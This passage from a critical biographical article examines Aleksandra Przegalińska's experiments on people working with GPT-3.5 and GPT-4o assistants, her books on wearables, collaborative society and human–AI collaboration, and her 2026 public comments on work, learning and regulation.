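The persona task helps explain these numbers. Participants invented a typical customer, or persona, and the judges looked at how detailed it was, how well it fitted the product and whether a campaign could build on it. The researchers print one participant's answers from each group. A woman working alone invented Julia, a 22-year-old IT student who dances ballroom and chews the gum after hard classes. A man working with the assistant described a health-conscious person who values "freshness, fun, and excitement" and likes convenience. He refers to the product as "your new chewing gum", which suggests that he pasted in the assistant's reply unedited.

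Julia is arguably the more useful customer, but on average the judges rated the personas from the assistant's group 1.01 points higher. Cohen's *d* measures the size of that difference relative to how much the scores vary. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 1.04 in the group with the assistant and 0.75 in the other, or about 0.89 when combined. Dividing 1.01 by 0.89 gives a *d* of 1.13.

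By a common rule of thumb, an effect size above 0.8 is large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with the assistant would outscore a randomly chosen person without it about 79% of the time on the persona task, and about 86% of the time on the average of all four tasks.

The judges often disagreed. The researchers measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when judges agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Alpha averaged 0.464. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised relying on values of 0.8 or more and drawing only tentative conclusions from values between about 0.67 and 0.8. Agreement also varied greatly between assessments. The highest value was 0.717 above the lowest, so the lowest was at most 0.283.

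The judges' disagreement is less damaging than it looks, because random disagreement makes scores noisier, which tends to hide a difference between groups rather than create one. Averaging three judges also removes some of the noise. A bias shared by all three would be worse. Participants at a Polish school wrote in English, and the printed answers from the woman working alone contain spelling mistakes that the assistant would not have made. If all three judges rewarded fluent English, the group using the assistant would have gained on every task, however good or bad its marketing ideas were. The researchers call the judges independent but do not say whether the judges knew which group had written each answer.

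### What the scores support

The experiment gives good evidence that people produced higher-rated marketing texts with GPT-3.5 than without it. The researchers randomly assigned participants to work with or without the assistant, and this comparison is the strongest part of the study. In their list of limitations, they nevertheless call the design "quasi-experimental", which usually means that participants were not assigned at random.

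Participants reported their familiarity with AI by answering "not at all", "a little bit" or "a lot" to a single question; the researchers did not assign it. The 13 people who chose "a lot" averaged 3.23 for their personas, against 1.95 for the 12 who chose "not at all". The researchers conclude from differences like this that firms need to train staff in AI to get its full benefit. But people who had used AI a lot by 2023 may also have been younger, more curious or better at English. The comparison also mixes people who had the assistant with people who did not, so part of the gap could arise if the group with the assistant included a few more of the experienced users. The researchers suggest the right remedy, which is to recruit beginners and train them.

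The researchers also claim that humans outperform AI in creative tasks, but the experiment could not show this because it had no group in which AI worked alone. The claim seems to rest partly on the finding that familiarity with AI made no significant difference to the product names, which the researchers take as a sign that human creativity may be irreplaceable. Yet the assistant itself improved the names by 0.71 points, and names were the highest-scoring task in both groups.

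The other finding is that people used a more varied vocabulary than the assistant in their chats. The team could save conversations from only one group of ten users, and dropped three conversations for being too short. If variety is measured as the ratio of different words to total words, it falls as a text gets longer because words repeat, so a person typing brief requests will score well without being creative.

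The inference from people to companies is even weaker. The researchers hypothesized that firms with advanced generative AI have a competitive advantage, but they tested this by comparing individuals' scores. One of their two theories, the resource-based view of the firm, also counts against the conclusion. In that view, a lasting advantage comes from resources that are valuable, rare, hard to copy and hard to replace. GPT-3.5 was valuable, but any competitor could buy access to it. In the other theory, task-technology fit, a tool helps when its abilities match what a task requires. This theory suits the data better, but because the assistant helped with all four kinds of task, the results give little indication of where the fit is poor.

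GPT-3.5 is also several generations old, and current models write far better, so the exact size of the gain is now mainly of historical interest. The lack of an AI-only group matters more than it did in 2023, because if people mostly paste in what a model writes, a good score is evidence about the model, and an employer can learn little from it about collaboration.

### Keeping the assistant at a distance

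Przegalińska and Ciechanowski returned to the question of closeness in a later experiment with Jesús Mascareño and Burkhard Wörtler. *When working closely with AI backfires* describes how 221 employees from Germany and the Netherlands developed a business idea with an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. With one randomly chosen group, the assistant acted as an equal partner, starting conversations and offering ideas unasked. With the other, it waited for questions and deferred to the person.

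Each participant then picked the best idea from the session and wrote a plan for carrying it out. Trained raters gave the choices an average of 2.76 out of 5 in the close-partnership group and 3.24 in the other. The difference nearly vanished when the available ideas were highly original. Przegalińska argues that constant exchange with the assistant breaks up the concentration that a good choice needs. She recommends that people use AI as a consultant when choosing between options.

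This qualifies the conclusion of the 2021 paper on managers and raises doubts about the design of the marketing assistant, which the team had built to keep a dialogue going. The evidence is stronger than for the earlier finding about familiarity, because the researchers set the degree of closeness themselves. However, both groups used AI, so the experiment shows that one way of using it was worse than another, but not whether people would have chosen better on their own.

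The results for the written plans are more ambiguous. Close partnership harmed the plans of people who made little use of the assistant's suggestions, while those who relied on it heavily wrote better plans overall. Przegalińska takes this as a reason to train people to use AI's output deliberately. But the team did not assign people to different levels of reliance. It measured reliance by how much of the assistant's language appeared in the final plan, so someone who copied a good plan without much thought would also count as a heavy user.

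## Books and public positions on AI in society

Przegalińska's experiments deal with particular assistants and tasks. In her books and interviews, she makes much broader claims about how technology is changing work, learning and politics, and supports them mostly with examples and other people's research. Three of her four English-language books have a co-author.

### Wearable devices at work

*Wearable Technologies in Organizations* (2019) is a short book on devices that employees wear, such as wristbands that record pulse and movement. Its subtitle, *Privacy, Efficiency and Autonomy in Work*, lists the values in conflict. A wristband that detects tiredness might prevent an accident in a warehouse, but a manager could use the same readings to see who rests too often. A device that prompts its wearer to speed up also takes away some of the worker's autonomy, even if nobody else ever sees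 the data. Wong and Renganathan reviewed the book in *Information Technology & Tourism*.

She returned to the subject a year later in *Collaborative Society*, which has a chapter on the Quantified Self movement, whose members track their own bodies and share the results. According to Karoń's (2020) review of the Polish edition, the chapter calls for principles on how makers of wearables may collect, share and sell data, because users have less bargaining power than makers. The argument is even stronger for employees, who may risk their jobs by refusing a device.

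### Collaborative Society

Przegalińska wrote *Collaborative Society* (MIT Press, 2020) with Dariusz Jemielniak, a sociologist and economist at Kozminski who had studied Wikipedia for years. His *Common Knowledge?* (2014) was the first ethnography of the site, a study of its community from the inside. According to Monoskop's *Dariusz Jemielniak* page, he found that Wikipedia combines openness with a bureaucracy partly borrowed from traditional organisations, which keeps it from being controlled by whoever chooses to edit.

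In their joint book, Jemielniak and Przegalińska argue that people have a strong drive to cooperate, that networked technology amplifies it, and that the resulting change reaches far beyond the economy. They therefore reject the phrase "sharing economy" for companies such as Uber and Airbnb. Putting someone up for the night used to be a favour, but a platform turns it into a purchase. They call this platform capitalism or the gig economy, and focus mainly on groups whose main motive for working together is not money.

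Wikipedia is their leading example of such "peer production". Its readers don't know the editors, so they have to trust the procedures editors use to check one another. Volunteers have opposed even the site's co-founder, Jimmy Wales, who could not simply overrule them. The volunteers gain power by making rules, but Jemielniak and Przegalińska warn that a community can later become trapped by its own bureaucracy.

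They also state that Jemielniak led the introduction and the chapters on the sharing economy, peer production, media and knowledge, while Przegalińska led those on activism and hacking for political ends, on private life online, and on the future. In her chapters she returns to Second Life, the virtual world she had studied in New York, and discusses the use of dating and messaging apps in political campaigns.

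Piotr Konieczny, who had reviewed *Common Knowledge?* in 2014, reviewed the joint book for the Journal of Sociology. In *When Collaboration Becomes Ubiquitously Digital*, Zygmuntowski (2019), also writing from Kozminski, questioned in detail the claim that collaborative groups are "the primal force behind many of the changes in modern society". A society becoming more collaborative should show less egoism, more trust and more collective action. The evidence fits equally well with a growing minority of keen collaborators and little change among everyone else.

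The best reply is the range of cases, from an encyclopedia and the Linux operating system to amateur laboratories. These cases show that unpaid groups can make things of great value. But successes alone cannot show what share of a society takes part, or that collaboration matters more than, say, cheap smartphones, so the "primal force" claim goes beyond the evidence.

Zygmuntowski also asked how Wikipedia's rules differ from strict corporate governance. The book's material answers this well, since volunteers write the rules and do not lose a salary if they leave. His point about money is harder to answer. Yelp and TripAdvisor rely on reviews that users write for free, and he wanted more attention to who profits from this labour. Jemielniak and Przegalińska raise these cases themselves, and he concedes that they end up close to the critics of capitalism whose theory they had set aside.

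Karoń recommends the book but finds that its central concept describes more than it explains. One definition she reports supports her criticism. It calls collaborative society a trend that "changes the social, cultural, and economic fabric of human organization", which assumes the effect that the book is supposed to demonstrate. She also reports a narrower definition, under which collaborative society is long-term, bottom-up activity by a group whose members have formed distinctive relationships by collaborating through technology. This definition is more useful because a researcher could look for such groups, count them and see what they achieve. As a short introduction in MIT Press's Essential Knowledge series, the book can reasonably stop at surveying the field, but in that case its title is too ambitious.

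### AI in business strategy

*Strategizing AI in Business and Education* (Cambridge University Press, 2023), also written with Jemielniak, moves from volunteers to organisations that have to decide what to do with AI. The Polish edition, *AI w strategii* (2024), has a subtitle about a "revolution" in management and doesn't mention education on the cover. Przegalińska and Jemielniak had already contributed to a Warsaw volume on schools and universities, *Sztuczna inteligencja (AI) jako megatrend kształtujący edukację* ("AI as a Megatrend Shaping Education"; Będkowski, Brdulak and colleagues, 2022). Companies and universities are an odd pair for a book on strategy, because a company gains no lasting advantage from a model its competitors can also use, while a university loses nothing if others teach as well as it does.

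Przegalińska's other main Polish book is *Sztuczna inteligencja: nieludzka, arcyludzka* (2020), written with Paweł Oksanowicz. The title, roughly "Artificial Intelligence: Inhuman, All Too Human", plays on Nietzsche.

### Converging Minds

Przegalińska wrote *Converging Minds* (2024) with Tamilla Triantoro, who also worked on the marketing experiment. Triantoro, a professor at Quinnipiac University's business school in the United States, studies online behaviour and the future of work and sits on the council of the research centre that Przegalińska heads.

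They argue that generative AI is most valuable as a complement to human minds. They reject the pursuit of artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human intellectual abilities, on the grounds that AI which supplements people has more practical potential and makes ethical and social agreement easier to reach. Final decisions should stay with people. Jaskowska (2024), in *Jak zostać ludzkim jednorożcem w erze algorytmów?* ("How to Become a Human Unicorn in the Age of Algorithms"), a review of the Polish edition, sets out the five forms of collaboration that they distinguish:

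- **Parallel:** the person and the AI system work separately towards one goal.
- **Contributory:** the system strengthens or extends what the person can do.
- **Team:** the system is an equal member of a group.
- **Hybrid:** the work combines elements of the other forms.
- **Synergistic:** person and system respond to each other continuously, revising as they go.

Przegalińska's business-plan experiment, in which close partnership led to worse choices, is a reason not to read the list as a ranking with synergy at the top.

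*Converging Minds* (Przegalinska and Triantoro, 2024) relies largely on cases from the arts. The best known is *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait that the Paris collective Obvious produced in 2018 with a pair of competing neural networks. The group trained the system on 15,000 portraits from the 14th to the 20th centuries. One network generated images and improved in response to the other's judgments of them. Christie's sold the portrait for $432,500. The price shows that a buyer wanted it, perhaps as a historical curiosity, but not how much of the work was the machine's. The book raises the question of who the portrait's author is.

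Two further cases support the thesis better than they first appear to. Przegalińska and Triantoro introduce *Hello World*, an album released by the French collective Skygge, as "entirely composed by artificial intelligence". They then describe a collaboration in which musicians supplied a theme or mood, a program generated passages, and the musicians refined, arranged and produced them. By contrast, the director of *Sunspring*, a 2016 short film, shot a neural network's script without changing it, and the story barely held together. The contrast is informative about the systems of 2016 and 2017, but it is poor evidence of what a current model can write unaided.

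The book's central sentence, "the role of AI is not to replace but to augment", is a recommendation phrased as a fact. In the same chapter, Przegalinska and Triantoro say that AI output rivals human work and sometimes surpasses it in complexity and aesthetic appeal, but add that rivalry "is not the direction". An employer who accepts that AI can rival human work may still choose to replace workers, and the marketing experiment gives no reason against doing so because it had no AI-only group.

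They wrote the book with AI and describe the process in an appendix. They used ChatGPT with Bing's search engine to help with research and text, and Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude for more specialised tasks. ChatGPT was good at producing ideas and a basic structure for chapters, but less useful where the subject needed a nuanced human understanding. The appendix is a candid account by two experienced users, but without a version written by hand to compare, there is no way to tell whether AI improved the book or only sped up the writing.

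Jaskowska calls the book inspiring and says it covers the dangers fully. Her main criticism is that Przegalińska and Triantoro often mention how AI could help limit climate change, but not the energy and water it consumes or the emissions from making and transporting hardware. They do list the demand for computing resources among the problems of generative AI, but that is a weak defence because Przegalińska knew the issue. The closing chapter of *Collaborative Society*, which she led, covers the hidden environmental harm done by information technology.

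CampusAI, a training company that Przegalińska advises, published the Polish edition, *Przenikanie umysłów*. According to Kozminski University's announcement of *Converging Minds* (2024), the Polish edition was the first title from the company's new imprint. Buyers could add access to the company's platform and ask a "BookBot" questions, and one of the book's two case studies is about building that platform. CRC Press, an academic publisher, published the English edition, so the book's argument does not depend on the company.

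### Work

Przegalińska and Triantoro call their ideal employee a "human unicorn" who is creative and adaptable, knows several AI platforms, writes good prompts and manages AI agents like members of a team. They expect AI to remove some jobs, especially in manufacturing and customer service, and to create others, such as AI trainer and AI ethicist. They are optimistic because they expect AI to lower costs, which would raise demand and in turn lead to innovation and new jobs.

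The last step in the argument, from higher demand to more jobs, is the weakest, because a company may give the extra work to more AI instead of more people. Earlier machines left people plenty of tasks that the machines could not do, but it is unclear how many such tasks will remain. Przegalińska's experiments did not cover wages or hiring, so they cannot answer that question, and her view of employment is a forecast.

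In June 2026 the news site naTemat interviewed her about whether people could take work back from AI (*Czy człowiek jest w stanie odebrać pracę AI?*). She said that young people who are considering a manual trade because it looks safe should take up metalwork or carpentry if it interests them (naTemat's *Bezpieczny zawód dla młodych w erze AI?*). She considers fear of AI alone a bad guide to a career, since work also fills a large part of everyday life. Her advice is sensible because people usually have some idea of what they would like to do all day, but nobody can reliably say which trades will be safe in twenty years.

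That August she went further and called being irreplaceable "a losing strategy" in naTemat's *Połowa Polaków nie nadąża za AI* ("Half of Poles Can't Keep Up with AI"). Yet in *Converging Minds*, she and Triantoro predict that as AI takes over technical skills, success will depend on empathy, negotiation, ethical judgement and other "soft" skills, which sounds like advice to become irreplaceable. Her remark fits better with their emphasis on adaptability, since a person who keeps learning does not need to find a task that machines will never master.

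She was commenting on a June 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, in which 38 per cent said they sometimes felt unable to keep up with AI and another 12 per cent said they felt this way very often. Age made little difference, but 57 per cent of women reported the feeling, compared with 43 per cent of men. ClickMeeting, which commissioned the survey, sells a platform for webinars and online training. The survey recorded how people felt about their skills and did not test those skills.

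### Learning and disinformation

*Converging Minds* warns about "cognitive outsourcing", in which people who rely on AI to express their thoughts may lose the ability to reflect and reason for themselves. Przegalińska raised the same concern in July 2026 on a podcast from the weekly Polityka. In the accompanying summary, *Czy AI oducza nas myśleć?* ("Is AI Unteaching Us to Think?"), Cieśla (2026) reports her saying that universities are moving towards oral examinations because teachers can no longer be sure who wrote an essay, and students can easily photograph and share a test.

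As a vice-rector, she is well placed to observe this change. Oral examinations solve the problem of authorship but take a lot of teachers' time, and they show only whether a student has learned something, not whether AI helped or hindered the learning. Her business-plan experiment does not show this either, because the researchers did not test what people could do afterwards without the assistant. A student might hand in better work every week and understand less by the end of term. The podcast also covered the opposite possibility, that bots could help people practise critical thinking.

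The conversation also covered deepfakes, meaning fabricated video or sound that passes for real. According to Cieśla, tools can already tell them from real footage fairly precisely, and they are currently easier to detect than machine-written text. Most viewers, however, lack the time or interest to check, or never think of it.

If viewers won't check videos, platforms and broadcasters have to check them before they spread. The technical claim is less certain, because detectors are trained on known forgery methods and those methods keep changing. It is an expert's opinion about the summer of 2026 and could soon be out of date.

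### Regulation and public debate

Przegalińska has advised legislators as well as the Polish government. In 2019 she wrote *State of the Art and Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a briefing for the European Parliament. Asked that year what AI is, she described it as a field of knowledge, research and practical deployment, and noted that experts in a recent Polish report had all begun their answers by saying it was hard to tell (*Zrozumieć człowieka*, Academia, 2019). Her definition works well for a university, but legislators need a narrower one because a law has to specify which products it covers.

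In *Converging Minds* she and Triantoro accept that AI needs national and international regulation. The risks they list are biased data, disinformation, loss of privacy, unclear responsibility for what AI systems do, and an arms race between states. They also warn of a "thin line" between sensible oversight and stifling innovation, and say that too much regulation can hold back technical progress and economic competitiveness. Hardly anyone would disagree with this warning, but it does not help to decide where the line should be, which is the point in dispute. The earlier demand in *Collaborative Society* was more useful, because it named the parties, the data and the uses that rules for wearables should cover.

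They also ask whether reliance on AI will weaken human agency in political decisions, and how to protect democratic processes from interference by algorithms. Jaskowska observes that these questions still lack concrete answers. The principle that people should make the final decision is a start, but an official who approves hundreds of AI recommendations a day may be deciding very little. A useful rule would also have to specify how much time and information the official needs, and who is accountable for mistakes.

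Przegalińska has also hosted *Coś Osobliwego*, a radio programme about technology and the future. Its title ("Something Peculiar") puns on the Polish word for the technological singularity. She has been a commentator on *Szkło kontaktowe*, TVN24's satirical television programme about the day's politics.
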